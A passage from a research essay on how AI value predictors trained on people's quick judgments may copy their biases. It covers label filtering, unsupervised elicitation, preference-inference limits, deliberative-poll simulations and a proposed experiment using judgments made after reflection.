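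*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses this kind of mixture, in which a model starts with one bias and then trains on labels with another. In its framework, mixing the two sources generally doesn't recover the truth. Suppose ordinary ratings are 2 points too high when an option helps a vivid victim, and a model that has read many committee transcripts rates the same options 1 point too low. The errors would cancel if the ordinary ratings had a weight of one third and the model's ratings had a weight of two thirds. But developers would have to know both errors to choose those weights, and if both sources rated these options too high, any average of the two would also be too high.

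Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that their student may have learned what good answers look like by reading them, because some of the answers in their text came from people or from stronger models. The same effect might account for most of the benefit of training on transcripts of deliberation, because transcripts usually record what people concluded. The method would then be using reflected judgments, though not as labels. Developers could measure this effect by training one predictor on complete transcripts and another on transcripts without their conclusions.

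### Choosing which labels to trust

An obvious remedy for wrong labels is to find and remove them. *Trust Functions* compares several ways of doing this. In one set of experiments, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model answered general-knowledge questions after training on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model. It scored 73.8 per cent before this training.

| Labels used for training | Student's accuracy | Share of the gain from correct labels |
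|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 74.7% | 12% |
| The supervisor was most confident | 75.1% | 18% |
| Two supervisors agreed | 76.7% | 39% |
| Scored highest by the trained filter | 80.9% | 96% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 100% |

The contrast is unusually large in this pairing. With Qwen models, even students trained on randomly chosen labels achieved between 71 and 87 per cent of the available gain. Still, the filter trained on correct answers did much better in this pairing than confidence or agreement, the two filters in the table that developers could apply to ordinary judgments without knowing which are right. Developers could also ask people the same question a week later and keep only the answers that didn't change.

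Such filters would remove slips, but they would remove a bias only if people were less confident, or disagreed more, when it affected them. Suppose a developer discards the 25 labels given with the least confidence in the hundred cases, and these are the 5 slips and 20 correct answers to difficult questions. Of the 75 labels that remain, 60 are correct and 15 are patterned mistakes. Accuracy is still 80 per cent, but patterned mistakes have grown from 15 to 20 per cent of the data.

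Some evidence suggests that people's confidence is a poor guide to their biases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects just as large among philosophers who said they already had stable opinions. Filtering labels by agreement can make the bias worse. If 80 per cent of people choose the child in the photograph but would choose the larger group on reflection, keeping only the majority's answer discards the correct labels from the other 20 per cent. *Trust Functions* similarly warns that its own method could amplify a supervisor's biases or suppress some viewpoints.

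The trained filter also tended to select easy cases. In chess, the puzzles it selected had lower difficulty ratings than a random sample. This accounted for part of the benefit to small students, since randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty also helped them. Those random puzzles didn't help the larger students.

A filter for values could keep only the cases where nothing distorts judgment. A developer could drop every dilemma with a photograph, train on the rest, and hope that the predictor would apply what it learned about need to dilemmas with photographs. This could remove the bias completely, but only if the developer already knows that photographs mislead people and the predictor does not fall back on a preference for vivid victims that it learned in pretraining. Filtering out dilemmas about relatives in the same way would erase a parent's partiality, which most parents would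 defend. The developer therefore has to decide which influences are biases before choosing what to filter.

### Consistency without labels

Since ordinary labels are the source of the bias, one might try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset so that the labels fit together. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels with a high score on

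score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can guess each label after reading all the other examples with their labels. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the chosen labels. An example of a contradiction is claiming both that answer A is better than B and that B is better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

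The search starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which stops it from getting stuck.

Models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. They scored 90.9 per cent against 92.0 on a test of common misconceptions, and 77.0 against 78.1 on checking solutions to mathematical problems. In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, they scored 68.0 per cent, against 65.5 for models trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude. The resulting assistant was better at chat and safety than one trained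 with human labels, and worse at mathematics and coding. Another reward model gave the two assistants about the same average score.

The result on misconceptions is the most encouraging for values, because the algorithm mostly chose the truth over false beliefs that many people share. But plenty of text explains why popular misconceptions are false, and a model can check them against much else that it has learned about the world. The comparison of chatbot answers is closer to value prediction, but its standard was the majority verdict of four annotators, while each human training label came from one person. A method can therefore beat single labels by avoiding individual slips, but correcting a bias that most annotators share would not improve its score.

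Consistency alone cannot show that a set of answers is right, because a bias can be consistent. Suppose the model assigns each of 100 labels, given the other 99, a probability of 0.95 when the labels follow people's ordinary pattern and 0.90 when they follow the reflected verdicts. Neither set contains a contradiction. Mutual predictability is about −5.1 for the ordinary pattern and −10.5 for the reflected verdicts, so the algorithm selects the biased set. It would select the reflected verdicts if the model could predict them better.

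Stricter consistency rules would only partly help with framing effects. A developer could require the same answer whether a question mentions lives saved or deaths, but that rule would not determine whether the answer should be the safe programme or the risky one.

An earlier method searches a model's internal activity for a feature that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite answers. Truth has this property, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can have it too. For example, the rule "the option with the photograph is the better one" gives a definite yes for one option and a definite no for the other, so it passes the test as easily as the right answer does. In their experiments, such methods found whichever feature was most prominent.

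Wen and colleagues hoped that mutual predictability would overcome this problem. They also showed a limit of their method, using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A community's unusual values would be just as hard to recover without asking its members.

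Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on harder data, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' algorithm that needs less compute. One dataset contained political claims that varied independently in accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which claims were factually correct, the labels from nearly all the methods matched political leaning better than accuracy. On mathematical problems, more prominent irrelevant features did more damage. Adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 and a change of tense by less than 2.

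Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on a mix of solutions to mathematical problems and liberal and conservative opinions. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions middling scores. But the methods, even those that judged the mathematics well, were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A value predictor built this way might confidently take one side in a reasonable political disagreement. The tests used Llama 3.1 models without step-by-step reasoning, so newer models might do better. But Canavan and colleagues also point out that such a failure could go unnoticed where correct labels don't exist.

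*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of what these methods have in common. It treats Wen and colleagues' algorithm, bootstrapping and debate between models as searches for the most *coherent* answers, those to which the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability. These answers also have the shortest description, if length is measured using the pretrained model's probabilities. On this account, consistency methods rely on the right answers being the simplest by the standards of existing text. If most writing about charity expresses people's first reactions, the simplest answers about charity may be biased.

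### Inferring what lies behind the choice

None of these methods uses an explicit account of how people make mistakes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms trained on human behaviour usually need one. They call a task an *inversion problem* when its goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's real opinion, that the data don't measure directly. The name comes from problems like sonar, where a submarine's crew must work backwards from an echo's travel time to an object's distance. The crew can do this only because they know the physics of sound in water.

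Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that orders food by learning what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags in the house. Because she always finishes them, the pantry orders more, in larger bags. It predicts what she eats very well but makes her worse off. More data would improve its predictions without showing what she wants to eat.

The same problem arises when a system learns from experts. One trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns to predict what radiologists will say about an X-ray, including when they are tired. Some research suggests that radiologists make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift. To correct for this, developers would need to know how long each radiologist had been working, and Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such system that records it. Developers of a value predictor would likewise have to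 record whatever might be distorting people's judgments.

Like Agan and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest learning from the differences between more and less automatic behaviour, such as the difference between clicking on an article and reading it to the end. But even the most deliberate behaviour in the data may be somewhat biased, and extrapolating beyond it requires a mathematical model of how bias changes as people become more deliberate. The bias might keep shrinking at the same rate or level off. Kleinberg and colleagues note that psychologists usually predict the direction of such effects, not their size.

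Partial corrections can still be useful. People tend to click on the first few search results even when better ones appear further down, and search engines have improved their rankings by allowing for this. They had to assume that users don't value a page for being at the top of the list, which hardly anyone would dispute, but they didn't need a complete theory of what users want. Modelling the bias may also work well for similar influences, such as the wording of a question or the order of the options, even without reflected judgments.

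Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a working example of such an inference for people who may have false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate pleasures. In their model, a reward worth *U* at delay *d* has a present value of *U* ÷ (1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and *d* in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), so a person will plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when day 30 comes.

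The algorithm infers people's preferences from the routes they take to lunch. One person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. The detour would be odd for someone who preferred doughnuts or didn't care about them, but it makes sense for someone who prefers the café and expects to be tempted. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop on two days out of three and took the detour to the café on the other. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model that didn't account for temptation assigned the person a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café.

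For the donor, this approach would estimate how much a photograph inflates her sense of need and then remove the effect. Li and Cai show that in linear models, developers who know exactly how each supervisor's judgments depend on the truth can use those judgments to recover everything about the truth except what all the supervisors ignore. For example, if people are known to count a vivid victim's need double, developers can halve it. But developers can't learn from people's judgments how much the number of victims should matter if nobody's judgments respond to that number at all.

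Evans and colleagues' algorithm could recognise temptation because they had specified what temptation looks like. It also assumed, rather than learned from the walks, that the café's greater total value was the person's real preference and that the pull of the doughnuts was a weakness. That assumption seems right for many people who take such detours. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that work of this kind usually assumes people choose in a fixed way, whereas people who reflect may change how they choose.

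### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no algorithm can learn both preferences and mistakes from behaviour without such an assumption. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

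Suppose two donors see a score for how much need each option would meet, and both add 2 points to the child's score when there is a photograph. One values only need, so the photograph misleads her about how much there is. The other also values helping someone she can picture, so she makes no mistake.

| Need met by helping the child / the group | Photograph? | Both donors choose | Better for the misled donor | Better for the donor who values a personal connection |
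|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 6 | Yes | Child | Group | Child |
| 5 / 6 | No | Group | Group | Group |
| 3 / 6 | Yes | Group | Group | Group |

The donors make the same choice in every possible case, so we can't tell them apart by observing more choices. An experiment that removed photographs at random would show that photographs influence both donors, but not whether either is making a mistake. Yet a value predictor should give different answers for them in the first case. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in people's interactions with AI systems, where a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

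Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour already knew that the problem has more than one solution, which is why *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "ill-posed". Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decisions. Observing a rational person in enough different situations can resolve much of the rest. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

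Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory, the usual remedy when many fit the data, fails too. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any reward function and planner that fit the donor's behaviour can be combined to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a pair in which the donor wants to do exactly what she does, and does it, is hardly more complicated than the behaviour. A realistic account would have to specify which of her habits are mistakes and how strong each one is, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative reasons for this last step but do not prove it.

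Simplicity therefore seems to favour treating ordinary judgments as values, as a value predictor does when it copies them. Simplicity also fails to rule out the absurd theory that the donor wants the opposite of what we suppose and always chooses whatever is worst by her own standards. Reversing both her wants and the planner that turns them into choices leaves her behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer.

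Assuming that people do roughly what they want easily rules out the absurd theory, but it doesn't help with the two donors in the table, who both do roughly what they want. Most ordinary disputes about bias are like this, in that the rival accounts agree about nearly everything but differ over whether one particular influence is a reason or a distraction.

Evidence about how people reach their choices might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. If we could see which calculation she had made, we would know what she wanted. But to do this with people, we would first have to know how to interpret the processes in their brains. A recording of the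 donor's eye movements would show only that she looked at the photograph for a long time, which either donor in the table might do.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, and that these can't come from observation alone. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions.

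The definition of an unreflective bias contains one of these assumptions, that a person's considered rejection of an influence is better evidence of her values than the choice she made under it. A sceptic could reply that the donor's considered statement is just more behaviour, and is itself the mistake. No observation refutes the sceptic, but most people would side with the donor. With that assumption, the two donors are easy to tell apart in principle, because one would disown the photograph's influence and the other would defend it, but their ordinary choices contain neither response. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against simply accepting what people say about their own rationality, because people's answers can change with the order of the questions or after they hear an argument for one side.

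## Using and testing against judgments made after reflection

Reflected judgments would distinguish the misled donor from the one who values a personal connection, but they are slow to collect. At an hour of reflection per case, a million labels would take about 500 years of full-time work. A realistic project will therefore have many ordinary judgments and few reflected ones. It can use the reflected ones to train a value predictor, to choose between predictors, or to measure how much bias a predictor has copied.

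### Fast and slow judgments

Before language models could answer such questions well, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to train models on this kind of mixture. They expected a person's quick answer to help predict the answer they would reach later, and to cost much less to collect. They were also motivated by safety, arguing that an AI system that imitates human decisions is promising only if it imitates deliberate ones.

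More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on two kinds of question. In estimation questions, they judged, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another (for instance, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms). In political questions, they judged whether a public figure's statement was true, and could search the web. Each person gave a probability three times per question. For estimation questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 for a slow answer. For political questions, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

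The models had to predict slow answers that the researchers had held back. In some runs, the training data included slow answers for only 10 or 3 per cent of the person-question pairs. The table gives the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Political claims: all slow labels, 10%, 3% | Estimation: all slow labels, 10%, 3% |
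|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123, 0.126, 0.127 | 0.098, 0.107, 0.114 |
| Matching people and questions by their pattern of answers (SVD) | 0.124, 0.126, 0.127 | 0.102, 0.113, 0.112 |
| Neural network version of such matching | 0.130, 0.131, 0.129 | 0.136, 0.136, 0.138 |
| Always 50 per cent | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
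| People's average answer when the claim is true, or when it is false | 0.112 | 0.111 |

On political claims, even the best model's error was only a tenth lower than that of always predicting 50 per cent. Predicting 100 per cent for true claims and 0 per cent for false ones did much worse than always predicting 50, because people remained unsure. If someone gives a true claim a probability of 70 per cent, a prediction of 50 has a squared error of 0.04 and a prediction of 100 has a squared error of 0.09. The prediction of 100 is closer only when the person's answer is above 75 per cent. The last row of the table uses whether a claim is true to predict how confident people usually are, and on political claims it does better than every model. A value predictor could similarly predict correctly which option people favour on reflection and still score badly because it overstates how many of them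 favour it or how sure they are.

Hiding nearly all the slow labels reduced accuracy only slightly on political claims, but accuracy there was already low. On estimation questions, the best model's advantage over the constant fell from 0.040 to 0.026.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. The fast and slow answers were too similar, because people's accuracy improved less with extra time than the researchers had hoped. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, so a model couldn't learn much about an individual. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the models of the time to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

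The first of these problems matters most for the question of copied bias. People often began near 50 per cent and became more confident with time, and they seldom leaned systematically towards the wrong answer, so their fast judgments didn't contain much bias for a model to learn. According to slides about the project, optimising for fast judgments might work well for slow ones at first but would ultimately diverge from them. Fast and slow judgments in the dataset differed too little to test that.

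The judgments are still public in a repository called *Predicting Slow Judgments*, and a current language model could make far better use of the questions' wording. But its training data may include the fact-checkers' verdicts, and predicting judgments about blue whales well would be little evidence that it could predict judgments about values. The researchers did start a third task, in which people rated how useful machine learning papers were to their own research, but too few volunteers took part.

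### Predicting the results of deliberation

Deliberative polls are a better source of judgments about policy made after reflection. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, often let them question experts, and then survey them again. Several researchers have recently tested whether language models can predict the results of the second survey.

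Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They had each of six models play 498 real respondents, given each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides, and debated in groups of six.

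| Share favouring resumption, among those choosing a side | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

Every simulation ended with a majority for halting construction, and the closest was 10 points from the panel's final share. A forecast that the panel's views wouldn't change would have been off by only 2 points. Agents who never saw anyone else's arguments ended with similar shares, so the simulated discussion contributed little. All six models correctly gave the real poll's outcome when asked directly, but their simulations still didn't reproduce it. However, the models ran with reasoning turned off, and the simulated debate was much more limited than the real three-day session.

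Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, obtained a similar result with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 US voters deliberated about national policy. On a 0-to-10 scale, participants became 0.21 points less hostile to the other party's supporters. Personas played by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Those played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, and those played by DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. Here too, predicting no change would have come closer to the human average than any of the five models did. Even when the experimenters replaced the policy briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, which contained no relevant arguments, the GPT and Gemini personas both became 0.75 points less hostile.

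These results count against premise 5, but both experiments asked models to act as people. A model might fail at that and still answer correctly if asked what people would conclude. Averages also make "no change" look like a better prediction than it is. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three deliberative polling events changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. If ten people move each way on a question by the same amount, the average stays the same although twenty people have changed their minds. An experimenter therefore needs each person's answers from before and after reflection to test whether a predictor anticipates these changes.

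Conversations with a chatbot might be a cheaper way to collect judgments made after reflection. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policies with one of six models or, as a control, chat about travel. Across 65 proposals, average changes in opinion after the policy discussions, which took about ten minutes, correlated with those in earlier deliberative polls. The travel chats produced no such correlation. However, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the chatbot conversations didn't narrow it. Also, if a chatbot has the same bias towards vivid victims as people do, talking with it could leave that bias in place, and the resulting labels would make a biased predictor look accurate.

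### Two situations that look the same

Li and Cai's two situations, which look identical without correct labels, show why comparing many groups of ordinary judgments can't replace collecting reflected ones.

Suppose two panels rate ways of spending money. Each option either helps children or adults, has a photograph or doesn't, and comes from a local charity or a distant one. The three features are independent, and each counts as +1 or −1, with both values equally common. The panels' ratings are

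first panel = 2 × children + photograph + local

second panel = −2 × children + photograph − local

The student knows whom an option helps and whether it has a photograph, but not where the charity is. Trained on the first panel, it learns 2 × children + photograph. Trained on the second, it learns −2 × children + photograph. People's reflected ratings follow one of two rules:

rule A = ½ × children + local

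rule B = −½ × children − local

The features are independent, so the average squared error is the sum of the squared differences in the weights. Under rule A, the first panel's error is (2 − ½)² + 1² + 0² = 3.25. Its student has the same errors about children and photographs but also misses the charity's location completely, so its error is 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25.

| Average squared error | If rule A is right | If rule B is right |
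|---|---|---|
| First panel | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of the first panel | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second panel | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of the second panel | 8.25 | 4.25 |

A developer who has the first panel's ratings should use them directly under rule A, where training a student adds 1 to the error, but should train a student under rule B, where doing so reduces the error by 3. If the developer trains a student on a mixture of both panels' ratings, the first panel should get five eighths of the weight under rule A and three eighths under rule B. However, the ratings, the panels' disagreements and the trained students are the same under both rules, so the developer can't use anything observable to choose between these options. Equal weights are the safest choice because they give an error of 2.25 under either rule, compared with 2 for the best mixture for that rule.

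The photograph is the part most like an unreflective bias. Both panels give it a point, and neither rule for reflected ratings counts it. Because both panels give the same point, it doesn't show up when the developer subtracts one panel's ratings from the other's. Averaging the ratings doesn't remove it either, since any weights that add up to one leave the full point in the mixture. That point accounts for half of the remaining error of 2.

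### What a few reflected labels can settle

If the developer knows that one of the two rules is right, they can identify it from a single accurate rating made after reflection. For example, an option that helps children through a local charity gets 1.5 under rule A and −1.5 under rule B.

Usually there are more possibilities and the labels are noisy. Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed can still be modest. When a developer uses *n* of them to choose how much weight each supervisor gets, the expected error above that of the best possible weights is at most

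*V* × *d* ÷ *n*

Here *V* is an upper limit on the average squared correct rating for any option, and *d* is at most the number of supervisors minus one. With five panels and *V* = 4, 160 ratings made after reflection keep the expected excess below 4 × 4 ÷ 160 = 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on the student's size, because the labels are needed only to make a few choices about how to combine existing students.

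The proof requires a student that learns linearly, meaning that training on a mixture of two panels' labels gives the same mixture of the two separately trained students. This holds when training fits only a final linear layer by least squares, with settings that don't depend on the labels, but not for ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. The proof also uses squared error and assumes that the correct labels come from a random sample of cases and have no systematic error. The impossibility half of the result holds for any student, linear or not, because the student gets the same labels in both situations and so learns the same thing from them.

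Even with well-chosen weights, the ratings still include the point that a photograph adds. To remove it, the developer has to compare the student's ratings with ratings people give after reflection, then correct the difference. In the example, the student rates options with photographs 1 point too high on average and the others 1 point too low. If reflected ratings also vary by about a point for unrelated reasons, 40 of them, half for options with photographs, would estimate that 2-point gap to within about 1 point. That is a small number of ratings, but it is enough only if the developer already thought to check photographs. Searching through hundreds of possible influences takes more ratings, because some influences will appear to matter by chance.

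For choices instead of ratings, *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) describes a correction of this kind. It uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often each true answer turns into each wrong one in a larger, untrusted set, and then trains a model to allow for those errors. Suppose people ordinarily choose the child in 25 per cent of cases where they would choose the group on reflection, and never make the opposite mistake. If 80 per cent choose the child in some case, the corrected share *p* satisfies

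0.8 = *p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* is about 0.73, and the model still favours the child. Now suppose that the developer estimates the error separately for cases with a photograph and gets 75 per cent. The same calculation gives *p* = 0.2, and the verdict reverses. A few reflected labels can thus correct a large number of ordinary ones, provided that the developer, or the model, can tell in which cases people go wrong.

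A random sample of reflected judgments can miss a bias altogether, especially if it is rare. Of the hundred cases of vivid victims and larger groups, 15 contain patterned mistakes, so a random sample of 20 would miss them all only about 4 per cent of the time. If a bias affects one case in a hundred, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including no example of it. Developers could collect extra reflected judgments on cases where they suspect a problem, or where a model gives different answers when asked for people's first thoughts and their judgments after reflection.

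### A test of copying

With enough pairs of ordinary and reflected judgments from the same people, experimenters could test the main claim directly. They would train one model on each kind of judgment and compare the two models on new cases where the judgments differ.

The closest existing experiment seems to be *RLHS* (2025), which trained chatbots to help people shop. One version learned from people's immediate feedback and another from feedback that accounted for simulated outcomes. People were very slightly happier at first with the version trained on immediate feedback. Once they learned how their purchases had turned out, they were clearly more satisfied with the other version and regretted fewer decisions. So later judgments can be better training labels than immediate ones. But these shoppers had learned new facts, so their first ratings weren't necessarily biased. The models were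 also giving advice instead of predicting judgments.

Collecting the pairs in everyday life is possible but slow. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately, and again after a related email arrived. In two weeks, eight participants produced 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the first rating and the second. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant lost confidence in an answer after a colleague pointed out that the workplace policy it described no longer existed. This change, too, came from missing information, so an experiment on bias should give people the relevant facts before their first judgment.

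The test could run as follows:

1. Write new dilemmas, so that no model has read a discussion of them, and fix the reflection procedure in advance. It might be an hour with specified arguments on each side.
2. Ask people for an ordinary judgment and later for a reflected one. Ask some people only for the reflected judgment, in case committing to a first answer influences the second. Ask others to judge twice without reflecting, to see how often answers change by chance.
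3. Train two copies of the same model on the same cases, one on ordinary judgments and the other on reflected ones.
4. Score both copies, and the model as it was before this training, against reflected judgments on held-out cases. Report the cases where the two judgments agree separately from those where they differ.

Suppose the hundred cases are the held-out set. The judgments differ in 20 of them, the 15 patterned mistakes and the 5 slips. The table shows how many cases several possible predictors would get right if the reflected judgments are counted as correct.

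| Predictor | 80 cases where judgments agree | 15 patterned mistakes | 5 slips | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary judgments, copies the whole pattern | 80 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Trained on ordinary judgments, corrects 9 mistakes and spoils 4 good judgments | 76 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Trained on reflected judgments, learns them perfectly | 80 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Always contradicts the ordinary judgment | 0 | 15 | 5 | −3 |

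The last predictor is useless but gets every disputed case right, so the experimenters need the 80 undisputed cases as well. They should also separate disputed cases caused by slips from those caused by bias. Otherwise, the predictor that copies the whole pattern, which gets 5 of the 20 disputed cases right, could seem to have partly corrected the bias when it has corrected none of it. The people who judged twice without reflecting would show roughly how many disputed cases to expect from slips alone.

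The strongest evidence for copying would be that the model often gave the reflected verdict before training on ordinary judgments and rarely gave it afterward. For example, the untrained model might give the reflected verdict in 10 of the 15 patterned cases, the copy trained on ordinary judgments in 2, and the copy trained on reflected judgments in 13. It would be further evidence if the number of reflected verdicts kept falling as the experimenters added ordinary labels.

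If the model trained on ordinary judgments still gave the reflected verdict in at least about 10 of the 15 cases, without getting many of the other 80 wrong, that would be evidence against copying. The result would need to hold up over longer training, since Burns and colleagues' student models often improved before they began to copy errors. It would also need to hold for biases that are easy to detect from the case, since a model might fail to copy a subtle bias only because it hadn't detected the pattern.

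Other results would be harder to interpret. If both copies failed on the patterned cases, the reflected judgments may have been too few or too hard to predict from the case. If the model gave the ordinary verdict before any of this training, its bias came from earlier training, so the value predictor would be biased but the experiment wouldn't show that the labels had caused it. If people changed their minds no more often after reflecting than after judging twice without reflection, premise 2 would fail for that procedure, and there would be no bias to copy.

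Researchers could use the same judgments to test remedies. A third copy, trained on ordinary judgments with the confidence loss, would show how many patterned mistakes the method corrects and how many good judgments it spoils. A fourth, trained on ordinary judgments plus a few dozen reflected ones, would show whether so few are enough to correct the mistakes.

This would take a lot of people's time, but no new technology. If 15 per cent of cases contain the pattern, about 670 held-out cases would include 100 that do, enough to estimate a model's accuracy on them to within about 10 percentage points. If one person spends an hour on each case, the test set alone takes about 670 hours, and having several people judge each case would multiply that. Shorter reflection would take less time but might not change people's judgments, just as the 15-second pause did not change framing effects among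 the philosophers.

### Reflection that nobody has done

The test detects copied mistakes only if people corrected them when they reflected. Suppose people correct the 5 slips and 9 of the 15 patterned mistakes after an hour's reflection, but would need a month to correct the other 6. A model that correctly predicts every judgment people make after an hour gets a perfect score, although it repeats those 6 mistakes. It would match the month-long judgments in 94 of the 100 cases.

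Experimenters could look for this by collecting judgments after five minutes, an hour and a week, training a model on the first two, and testing it on the third. If the model predicted the week-long judgments well, they would have some reason to trust its predictions of judgments after a month. The trend might not continue, though, because a person can think along the same lines for a week and then meet someone whose life doesn't fit that thinking. Some changes in moral opinion, such as the rejection of slavery, took generations of argument among people who started from very different positions. Experimenters can't collect the judgments such a process would produce before it has happened, so a model's predictions of them have to be extrapolated from shorter reflection.
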